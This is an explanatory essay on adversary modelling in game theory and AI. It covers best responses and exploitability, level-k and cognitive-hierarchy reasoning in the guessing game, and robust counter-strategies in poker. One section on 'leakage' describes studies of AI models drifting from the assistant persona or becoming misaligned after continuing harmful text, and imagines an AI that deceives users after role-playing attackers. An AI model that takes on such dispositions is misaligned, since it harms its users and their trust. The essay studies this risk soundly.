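# How detailed an AI's model of an adversary should be, and when detail becomes hazardous

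## What detail means in a model of an adversary, and four ways it can do harm

An adversary model is whatever an agent uses to predict an opponent's choices. It can be as simple as a tally of past moves or as elaborate as a running imitation of the opponent's reasoning. Poker programs, security planners and intelligence services all rely on such models, and so will AI systems that face attackers or hostile AI systems. Game theorists have long asked how detailed these models should be. In AI safety, detail also carries a risk, because an AI that closely imitates a hostile mind might lose to it or come to resemble it.

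*A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines opponent modelling as the ability to use prior knowledge and observation to predict the behaviour of agents whose internal states may be partly hidden. Researchers in the work it reviews expect a more accurate estimate of the opponent to produce a better strategy. According to the survey, they rarely state this expectation, and many studies never test it because they measure how well the model predicts but not how well an agent using it then plays.

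### Three models of one attacker

The defender of a company's network wants to know how the next attacker will try to get in. The simplest model is a count of how past break-ins began. If sixty of the last hundred break-ins at similar firms began with a fraudulent email, thirty with unpatched software and ten with a stolen password, the defender puts the probability that the next attacker will use a fraudulent email at 0.6.

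A fitted choice model goes further by using a formula to score each route on its reward, effort and risk of discovery, with weights that the defender estimates from past attacks. Because it works from features of the routes, it gives a probability even for a server that nobody has attacked yet. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a defending program monitors an attacker and updates its estimates of the attacker's biases. For example, if the attacker keeps using an action that works worse than they expected, the program raises their score for confirmation bias. It can then simulate how the attacker would respond to a planned deception.

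The defender can also give a language model a description of the network, tell it to play the attacker, and ask for its next move. The US Central Intelligence Agency has built a similar tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

The count, the formula and the role-player differ in three separate respects, so they don't fit on a single scale from rough to detailed.

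Depth is the number of steps of "what I think you think" in an adversary model. A defender who guards the richest server because she assumes attackers will target it has thought one step beyond them. An attacker who foresees this and targets the second-richest server has thought one step further. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) uses only shallow reasoning, with a level-1 defender who plays the best reply to a level-0 attacker. That attacker is a learning program that adjusts to its own payoffs and has no model of the defender, so an opponent without any depth can still adapt. The levels are an assumption about which player is more sophisticated, and the researchers do not claim that the people who played the defender actually computed the best reply.

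Resolution is the number of situations and parameters the model distinguishes when describing behaviour. The defender could split the count by industry, weekday and software version into a thousand rows without making it any deeper. Nashed and Zilberstein illustrate the range of resolutions with robot football, where a team can predict where one opposing robot will be a moment from now, whether that robot is acting as an attacker or a defender, or whether the whole side will turn aggressive in the second half. The best level is unknown, and finding it is tedious because changing what the model predicts usually forces a redesign of most other parts of the system.

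Enactment means predicting an adversary by taking its role and making its choices, as an actor or a role-playing language model does. Its attraction is that the role-player may come up with a route that nobody listed, whereas a formula can only assign probabilities to the routes its builder listed. But an enactment need not be deep or detailed. A role-player given a one-line brief may produce a stock villain.

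### Best responses and what they risk

If the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors gives the winner one point, the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it can include chance, as in "play rock half the time".

Suppose a player has watched an opponent long enough to model them as playing rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against that opponent, paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, paper averages 0.25 a round, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest if the model is exactly right.

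A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In this game, both players choose each move a third of the time. Someone who plays this way averages zero against every opponent, including the rock-lover, so they give up the 0.25 but can't be beaten on average. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a system that adapts to its opponents in games with hidden information, contrasts this worst-case guarantee with the best response, which can lose heavily if the model of the opponent is wrong. Exploitability measures that danger as the amount a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best placed to punish it. If a player always chooses paper, that opponent always chooses scissors and wins 1 every round.

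The player can compromise by tossing a coin each round, playing paper on heads and picking evenly among the three moves on tails. The player then plays paper two thirds of the time, and rock and scissors a sixth of the time each. Compared with trusting the model fully and always playing paper, this halves both the expected gain and the exposure to loss.

| Strategy | Average win if the model is right | Exploitability |
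|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper (best response) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Even mix of paper and uniform play | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The strategy in the last row does better than the coin toss in both respects. It drops scissors, the one move that loses money against this opponent, and moves that probability to rock, which beats any opponent who switches to scissors. Poker researchers find such mixtures with the restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains as planning for an opponent who follows the model with a fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response to you.

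Always playing paper wins 0.25 on average against an opponent who fits the model, and loses 1 against an opponent who counters it perfectly. If the opponent must be one of these two, always playing paper has a positive expected value only when the model is right more than 80% of the time.

### Error, exploitability and leverage

Added detail can hurt the agent that uses it in four ways:

- Error: the detail is wrong, and the agent relies on it.
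- Exploitability: acting on the model takes the agent away from safe play and opens a weakness that an opponent can punish.
- Leverage: the adversary gains an advantage because it knows that someone is predicting it.
- Leakage: the modeller's own dispositions move towards those of the adversary, and the change shows outside the modelling task.

Adding detail to a model can make it easier to mistake chance for a habit. An opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability will show rock in at least four of eight rounds about 26% of the time. Suppose the player tries to catch subtler habits by keeping a separate tally for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round. After 72 rounds each tally holds about eight entries, and on average two or three of the nine will suggest a preference for rock that does not exist. Nashed and Zilberstein note that models that try to copy an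 opponent's policy directly may overfit in this way to a handful of examples, while very compact descriptions lose real nuances. A model can also have the wrong structure, and an opponent may then defeat it unintentionally by reasoning differently from how the modeller assumed.

Having a model play the adversary can introduce further errors. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and compared a language model's choices in character with its choices once the character was removed. For three in four choices, what the model did by default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model held back when the character would have pressed on. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play scheming villains as impulsive ones. A defender who relied on role-play like this would prepare for an attacker who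 is more timid or clumsier than the real one.

A model can make a player exploitable even if it was accurate when made. The opponent may truly favour rock today, but a player who answers with paper will lose when the opponent switches to scissors. The opponent may even have played rock on purpose to teach the player to answer with paper, which game theorists call the "get-taught-and-exploited problem". Nashed and Zilberstein trace this problem to a result by Ganzfried and Sandholm that a player generally cannot leave equilibrium to exploit someone without becoming exploitable, though Ganzfried and Sandholm later found exceptions.

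Experiments on computed games also show that tuning a strategy to a model of the opponent can make it exploitable. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) considers opponents who make mistakes, but make the more damaging ones less often. In randomly generated zero-sum games, one strategy tuned to such an opponent was highly exploitable, while another that allowed for robustness did much better. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) grants that a full best response to a single estimate of the opponent can be very highly exploitable, but argues that planning for an opponent who punishes every weakness is excessively cautious when one is fairly confident in the model. If the opponent differs only slightly from the estimate, the best response does only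 slightly worse. This is a fair point about honest estimation errors, but it is much less reassuring against an adversary who shaped the estimate. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) therefore has the agent compute each candidate strategy's worst case in the original game, so that the limit on its losses no longer depends on the learned model.

Leverage can do harm even when the adversary model is entirely correct. Imagine a criminal group that adopts a rule of publishing the files of every firm that refuses to pay, even when publishing hurts the group and earns it nothing. If no firm could foresee the rule, the group would have no reason to keep it. A firm whose model is good enough to predict the publication pays, and such payments make the rule worthwhile for the group. Better prediction therefore makes the firm's position worse, as long as the group knows that the firm is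 predicting it. Exploitability doesn't require that knowledge, since a player who chose scissors by luck would still win 1 a round against an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent who teaches and then exploits is a borderline case, because playing rock to teach the other player only makes sense if that player is keeping count.

All three hazards can arise without any change in the modeller's values. The defender who guards the wrong server or pays the ransom still wants what they wanted before. Leakage is a change in those values, or at least in the dispositions that express them. An example would be an AI system that spent weeks playing attackers and then began to deceive its own users in ordinary work.

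### Leakage and how to test for it

Most of the evidence on leakage in AI comes from language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict how a piece of text continues, using an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. To continue a story or a forum thread well, a model has to predict what particular people would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. It treats the helpful assistant that users meet as another persona, which developers refine through further training on dialogues, but leaves open how complete this account is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the later training ties models only loosely to the assistant, so a model can move away from it during a conversation, which the paper calls persona drift.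 Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, while an instruction in a prompt does not. *Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's activations, its internal numerical states while it processes a text, when it was showing a trait such as flattery and when it was not. The difference gave the researchers a pattern that they could monitor, or add to the activations to bring the trait out.

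Evidence of leakage would be a change in the model's behaviour outside the modelling task, measured before and after, that is larger than the change in a control that modelled someone harmless. Villainous lines produced while playing a villain don't count, because the task calls for them. The control is needed because any role-play might unsettle later behaviour. Suppose an AI deceives users in 2% of unrelated tasks before the exercise and in 9% after playing an attacker, while an identical copy goes from 2% to 6% after playing a gardener. Playing an attacker in particular then accounts for 3 points of the 7-point rise, and role-play in general accounts for the other 4.

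Psychologists have run a similar test on people. In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (2019), Meyer, Zhao and Tamir asked participants to rate how they had felt during 42 events in their own lives, imagine how someone else would feel in some of the same situations, and then rate their own memories again. Participants imagined a similar friend for a third of the events, the average American for another third, and nobody for the rest, which showed how much ratings change when people simply answer twice. Across eight studies, people's descriptions of themselves moved towards the person they had imagined. None of the people they imagined was an adversary, and a revised memory is not the same as a changed disposition to act.

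*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hostile case. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, on money or on extreme sports, and then asked it questions on other subjects. The advice was worded identically in two versions of the test, but appeared in the first as earlier answers for the model to continue and in the second as documents to consult. The share of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher in the first version, and stayed below 1% in the second. The gap remained when the researchers kept only questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime. Safe advice of matched length, with an instruction to continue in its style, produced no misaligned answers, so the harmful content was necessary too.

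This result comes closest to cleanly separating enactment from information. Gemini could read about bad conduct without adopting it, but adopted it when the text invited it to continue behaving that way. The effect was smaller in Grok and did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. No one asked Gemini to predict an opponent, so the result is more about how leakage happens than how often adversary modelling would cause it.

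A change in a model can show up in its activations as well as its behaviour. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the activations whether a model is treating a statement as true, scaled so that typical false statements scored 0 and typical true ones scored 1. As a control, they used false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Prompting a model to play the role changed what it said but left its representation of truth largely in place. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the score of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05. In a version of the same model that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training on bad behaviour, the score of false statements that denied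 or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The two figures concern different kinds of statement, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track how likely a sentence is to appear in text. The gap is still wide enough to show that two models can both talk like someone else when only one of them has changed much internally.

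## The guessing game: how many steps ahead to reason

Economists use a number game to measure how many steps ahead people reason. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The best choice depends on what everyone else picks, so each player needs a model of the others. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which people guess which faces others will judge the most beautiful. Economists therefore often call the number game a beauty contest.

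### From 50 down to zero

A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to reason this way picks 22.2, and further steps give 14.8, 9.9 and 6.6. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and a level-k player gives the best response to opponents who are all at level k − 1. In a group so large that one guess barely moves the average, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k.

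The guesses approach 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. A player can also reach 0 by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and the argument repeats until only 0 is left.

Equilibrium play can't be beaten on average in rock-paper-scissors, but it offers no such protection in a guessing game with three or more players. Camerer and colleagues report that groups typically average between 20 and 35. If the average is 35, the winning number is 23.3. Level 2 misses that by about 1, level 1 by 10, level 5 by 16.7 and the equilibrium guess by 23.3, so someone who reasons all the way to equilibrium is further off than someone who takes a single step.

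With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 cannot lose and neither player needs a model of the other. Most people miss this. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

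A level-k player believes that everyone else is exactly one step behind, which is an odd thing to believe about a crowd. In the model that Camerer and colleagues propose, players expect a mixture of shallower thinkers. The share of people who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The share of people who reason k steps ahead is τ/k times the share who reason k − 1 steps ahead, so the shares eventually shrink quickly. The researchers chose this formula because each extra step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer people should manage it.

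Zero-step players choose at random. Everyone else knows the relative numbers of the players who think fewer steps than they do, and ignores the rest. A k-step thinker therefore believes that the share of h-step thinkers is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and 0 for all others,

and gives the best response to that mixture.

Suppose τ is 1.5. Zero-step players then make up 22.3% of the population and one-step players 33.5%. A two-step thinker considers only these two groups, so their shares are rescaled to 40% and 60%. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the two-step thinker guesses 26.7 rather than 22.2.

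| Steps of thinking | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The guesses in the last column stop falling. A population like this one averages about 33.5, which makes 22.3 the winning number, and the five-step guess in that column almost matches it. A level-k player who takes the same five steps guesses 6.6, which is far too low, because that player believes everyone else has taken four steps. Reasoning further ahead does almost no harm if the player's model still includes shallow players, but it also adds almost nothing after the third or fourth step.

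### Where the figure of 1.5 comes from

The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the pioneering experiment in 1995. Her German students played in groups of about 15, and their guesses averaged about 37, which fits a τ of 1.1. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, none of her participants chose 0 at first, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Guesses fell towards 0 when the same group saw the earlier results and played again.

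Newspaper readers reasoned much further ahead. Across three contests with 7,884 entrants, the average guess was 23 and the best-fitting τ was 3.0. The most common guess was 1, far below the 15 or so that would have won. The entrants had chosen to enter a newspaper puzzle, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data, including these. Their estimates of τ range from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median was 1.55 and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers conclude that 1.5 is a good guess for a new game. That is a reasonable default for an unknown member of the public, but probably a poor one for professional attackers.

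They also calculated what a player would earn by trusting each theory. A player who knew everyone's choices in advance would earn more than the participants did. Best responses to the cognitive hierarchy model captured between 17% and 71% of that extra. Best responses to the equilibrium forecast captured between 3% and 39% in four of the five sets of games. In the fifth, a player who trusted equilibrium would have earned less than the participants.

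### Does a person have a level?

All these numbers depend on what a player with no strategy is assumed to do. Camerer and colleagues call random choice a placeholder, and people's own accounts suggest other starting points. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method* classifies the messages players send to their teammates by level of reasoning.

The examples in this 2026 paper use starting points of about 50 to 55, 60 and 90. From 60, the successive guesses are 40, 26.7 and 17.8, and from 90 they are 60, 40 and 26.7. A guess of 26.7 could come from a two-step thinker who started at 60, a three-step thinker who started at 90, or a two-step thinker in the cognitive hierarchy who started at 50. An observer who doesn't know the starting point can't tell from the guess how many steps the player reasoned.

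The depth of people's reasoning also changes with the situation and the opponent. Camerer and colleagues found that the best-fitting τ in a pricing experiment was 0.6 when players did well by matching each other's prices and 2.6 when they did well by pricing differently. People may have thought harder in the second version because misjudging the others cost them more. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes a repeated negotiation game in which people unknowingly faced programs that reasoned to different depths. They considered what the opponent thought they were thinking much more often when the program reasoned that way too. A level measured in one game is therefore weak evidence of how deeply the same person will reason in another.

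The cognitive hierarchy assumes that players choose optimally given beliefs about each other that may be wrong. A rival theory, quantal response equilibrium, assumes correct beliefs but noisy choices. Camerer and colleagues compared the hierarchy's fit with that of equilibrium without such noise, so their results do not settle which of the two theories is better. The team messages favour the hierarchy, at least in guessing games, because players describe reasoning in steps.

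### Opponents who think further

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than they do. Camerer and colleagues chose this assumption because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill, and because a version in which players recognised others at their own depth fitted five data sets worse. The model may well describe people accurately, but an AI that chose its own moves this way would fail to anticipate its most capable opponents.

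The player from the previous section thinks an opponent favours rock, and so always plays paper. Suppose the opponent predicts this and plays scissors ten times in a row. Under the player's model, the chance of that is less than one in a million. The player still cannot conclude that the opponent is predicting them, because the model assigns that possibility a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. The player can revise the tally, decide that the opponent favours scissors and switch to rock, but an opponent who predicts the switch will play paper.

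*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulates contests of this kind. Its zero-order program predicts that the opponent will repeat past moves and responds to that, so it does more than a level-0 player. A first-order program predicts the opponent's move by working out what it would do in the opponent's position. A second-order program allows for an opponent that does the same, and so on. Each program tracks which order has been predicting well and can drop to a lower one, but it cannot go above its maximum.

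The programs played 20-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, and the results were averaged over 500 matches for each pair of learning speeds. First-order programs beat zero-order ones unless they learned very slowly, and won almost every round when both sides learned fast. Second-order programs beat first-order ones by nearly as much. Third-order programs had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order programs had none over third-order ones, so whichever of those two learned faster won.

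Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so three steps of countering bring a player back to their starting move. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers added a version with five moves, each of which still loses to exactly one other. Third-order reasoning did little better. The pattern also held in a bidding game played over several rounds. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports similar diminishing returns in a simulated market.

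According to De Weerd and colleagues, a third-order program has trouble predicting a second-order one because the second-order program keeps changing strategy. When all its predictions begin to fail, the second-order program loses confidence in them and falls back to the simplest play, then recovers when its opponent adjusts. Predictability also mattered in a version where two different moves beat each move. Opponents sometimes had two equally good replies, so reasoning about them helped less. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that a shallow player might avoid being outguessed by a deeper one by not always choosing the option that looks best.

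They also found that in simple games a program seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from modelling what the opponent was thinking. In those games, keeping a longer record would help more than reasoning another step ahead.

### How deep language models go

Alekseenko and colleagues told five language models that they were playing against students like Nagel's, and collected 50 guesses from each. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.9 and Claude Sonnet 4 16.2, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini averaged about 22. The real students had averaged 36.7, so a guess of 24.5 would have won. The researchers call the models more sophisticated than the students because they guessed lower. By that measure the two GPT models were the least sophisticated, but they came closest to winning. The researchers also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge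 as its opponents, so it is hard to tell whether a model that guessed low mispredicted the students or failed to play like one.

Most models play as if other AI systems reason more steps ahead than people do. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models, and 21 of them clearly distinguished between human and AI opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a model could play this way just from having learned that AI systems are supposed to be good at game theory. A guess of 20 is sensible against people, since it falls between the winning numbers for Nagel's students and the newspaper readers. A guess of 0 against AI models is much riskier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Kim also tested, had a median guess of 50 whoever the opponents were, and a few players like that would pull the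 winning number well above 0.

People make the same assumption about AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and those who chose 0 against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability. Both models had guessed 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances, because any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. Even 0 wins, since it pulls the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Against seventeen guesses of 50, the target would be 31.5 and a player who guessed 0 would lose.

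Other contests suggest that depth of reasoning is only part of what makes a good player. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did at repeated rock-paper-scissors. The language models detected patterns in their opponents' play much earlier, and the programs that best described their behaviour contained larger opponent models than the programs that best described people's. People did better in the tournament that Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran for *Not Yet* (2026). Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. After language models joined, humans took all of the top ten places, and many of the models submitted stereotyped allocations. Deeper reasoning helped only when it matched the depth that the field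 required, and entrants who reasoned less or more deeply than that had no clear advantage over those with primitive strategies.

An AI that faces a real adversary has to work out how many steps ahead to reason, usually from the adversary's behaviour. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models instead retrieve a fixed level for each type of game. In a repeated game where players contribute to a shared pot, people contributed less from round to round, but the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models of every size stayed flat or rose. These are old models, and they may have failed to adjust their contributions for reasons other than a fixed level of reasoning.

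In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested newer models more directly: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They built games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move, so the move reveals the depth. In one, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A player with no strategy asks for 70, and players at successive levels ask for 68, 66, 64 and so on.

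When the researchers described the opponent's level, every model came within one step of the right depth in more than 80% of trials in every game. Sonnet tended to stop one step short at greater depths, though the best responses it did calculate were correct.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy records, they were exactly right 80% to 91% of the time in the points game, but only 10% to 18% in an auction and less than 3% in a bargaining game. Models did better in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. Sonnet was right in 40% of those trials and 19% of the others. However, it wrote this in only 6% of trials, and the comparison does not show that writing it helped. Against opponents who were not reasoning at all, one best response would have been enough, but the models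 often identified the opponent's move correctly and then acted several steps beyond it.

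## Poker: acting on a model that may be wrong

A poker player needs a much more detailed model than a player in the guessing game, who can summarize a whole crowd with one number. A poker opponent may bet differently with strong and weak hands, before and after a raise, and in each betting round. The model has to estimate all of these behaviors, and some of the estimates are bound to be wrong.

Researchers at the University of Alberta measured how much players lose through such errors in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, players can fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise by a fixed amount. The researchers counted winnings in thousandths of a bet per hand, the unit for all the Alberta results below. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Luck affects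 results so much that it takes over a million hands to be 95% certain that a player with an advantage of 10 is the better one.

### Counting how a program plays

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of seven poker programs by watching them play. The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, too many to study one by one, so they sorted the cards in each betting round into five groups, roughly by strength, which left 6.45 billion states. They counted how often each program took each action in each situation. If a program had raised 30 times out of 100, its model raised 30% of the time in that situation. Where they had never seen a program act, its model always called.

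The researchers typically used five million hands for each program, though one million gave reasonable results. They had each program play an opponent that called or raised at random, because a program rarely gets into unusual situations against good opponents.

They then computed the best response to each model in the simplified game and played each one in the full game against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. One of the seven was PsOpti4, half of the pair that had won the 2006 computer poker competition. The best response to PsOpti4 won 137 from it, compared with a previous high of 75. But the same strategy lost to every other opponent and averaged a loss of 129 across the whole field.

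The best response to A60, a failed experiment with glaring weaknesses, won 2,170 from A60 but lost 701 to another failed experiment. Every best response designed for a different program lost to A60, while near-equilibrium play beat it by 93. Even a small error in the model reduced winnings. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long the computation had run. The best response to one of them won 75 from the other, 30% less than the 106 won by the response designed for that program.

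### Trusting the model part of the time

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was the restricted Nash response, a strategy that can be a mixture such as two thirds paper and one third rock. It is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game, where a hidden coin toss before each hand determines whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability p, or can play freely. The response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1.

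Let W be what a strategy wins on average against the model, ε its exploitability, and v what equilibrium play earns. When the opponent is free to choose, they choose whatever hurts the player most, so the player gets v − ε. The player's average in the modified game is therefore

p × W + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

The restricted Nash response wins at least as much against the model as any other strategy with the same or lower exploitability. This is because it maximizes the average of two results, one against an opponent who follows the model and one against an opponent who is free to play the best response. A strategy that won more against the model without being more exploitable would have a higher average, which is impossible.

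In this formula, p sets how much extra exploitability the player accepts for each extra unit of winnings against the model. The limit is one unit at p = 0.5 and nine units at p = 0.9.

This trade-off favours the cautious player. Suppose two strategies each win the most possible for their exploitability, and a player tosses a coin before every hand to choose between them. The player's average winnings against the model are halfway between those of the two strategies. The player's exploitability is at most halfway, because the opponent has to find a single strategy that exploits both. A graph of the best possible winnings against exploitability therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and the first increases in exploitability add the most profit. In rock-paper-scissors, the first third of a point of exploitability adds twice as much profit as the other two thirds.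 In poker, Johanson and colleagues found that the graph bent sharply, so a player could become far less exploitable by giving up a little profit.

For the tournament, p was chosen separately for each model so that the strategy's exploitability was about 100. The table shows the results for the two responses to PsOpti4 and for near-equilibrium play.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Average against the other seven | Average against all eight |
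|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 | 43 |
| Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 | 56 |

The restricted response avoided the heavy losses, but near-equilibrium play earned more over the whole field. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be right. These figures give rough thresholds if the opponent is either PsOpti4 or one of the other seven, with those seven equally likely. Near-equilibrium play earns the most when the chance of facing PsOpti4 is below about 31%, the restricted response between 31% and 80%, and the full best response above 80%. The thresholds are rough because the results involving PsOpti4 are accurate only to about 20.

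A program can also keep several responses ready and learn during a match which one works. Johanson and colleagues built one program with four best responses and another with four restricted responses. Both programs favoured whichever response had been winning. Each played 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that the researchers had not modelled. The program with restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play did, while the one with best responses did poorly. The restricted responses evidently exploited weaknesses that many poker programs share.

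### When there are too few observations

The proof about restricted responses covers only winnings against the model, but the real opponent may play differently. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested how much this matters with an opponent based on a program called Orange. Orange's designers had computed its strategy for a version of poker that pays winners 7% extra, so it played slightly too aggressively in ordinary poker. A perfect response could win 28 from it.

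When the model was built from a million games, raising p increased winnings against the model, but beyond some point it reduced winnings against Orange itself. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 games, trusting it more made the player both less profitable and more exploitable, so the player did better to ignore it and play the equilibrium.

A million games of Orange playing against itself didn't help either. Orange's strategy avoided some situations, so the model had no data on them and used its default assumption that Orange would call. The counter-strategy then relied on exploiting calls that Orange would not have made.

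Johanson and Bowling concluded that a single value of p was the wrong way to express trust. Every hand includes early betting, so it provides many observations, while a particular sequence of raises on the last card may occur only once or twice. Their data biased response sets p separately for each situation, based on how many times they have seen the opponent act there. Under one rule, trust rises in equal steps over the first ten observations and then stays at a chosen maximum. If the maximum is 0.9, three observations give a trust of 0.27. With no observations, trust is 0 and the method prepares for the worst an opponent could do there, so it no longer needs the assumption about calling.

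They compared four such rules. The one that gave full trust after a single observation still did worse against Orange as the maximum rose, so the assumption about calling was only part of the problem. Tallies with very few entries also misled the player. The other three rules avoided this, even with the maximum set to 1. With 100 or 1,000 observed games, the player gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, as long as the maximum was below 1. Games that Orange played against itself also became useful, though less so than games against a random player.

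Another of the rules sets trust to n/(n + s) of the maximum after n observations, where s is a constant. With s = 1, trust reaches half the maximum after one observation and ten elevenths after ten. Suppose a player starts with an opinion about the opponent's habits that carries as much weight as s observations, but does not know which opinion to hold. Johanson and Bowling proved that this rule, with a maximum of 1, gives the strategy with the best worst case across all those opinions.

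The data biased response makes extra detail much less dangerous. Finer divisions leave fewer observations in each situation, so the method gives less weight to the model's predictions there. The added detail then brings little benefit until more data arrive, but it also does little harm.

### Opponents who plant a pattern

Counting observations protects a player from being misled by chance, but not from the get-taught-and-exploited problem, in which an opponent sets up a false pattern and then exploits the player's response to it. If an opponent deliberately folds too often for 500 hands, the player will have a large, accurate record of those folds and can still be exploited. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore treats deceptive opponents and modelling errors as separate problems, and finds that most earlier methods handle only one of them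 well.

Waiting before exploiting an opponent doesn't solve this problem, because a deceiver only has to keep up the pretence until the waiting ends. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), for example, describes an algorithm that plays near-equilibrium poker for a fixed number of rounds while it watches the opponent, and recommends continuing that way if no clear weakness appears.

However, the deceiver may lose something by pretending, and Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) based a guarantee on this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. They call a way of playing a repeated game safe if it earns at least the equilibrium value on average, whatever the opponent does. A player can exploit an opponent and stay safe if the opponent makes what they call gifts, which are mistakes that lose even against equilibrium play. The player can risk as much as the opponent has already lost through these gifts.

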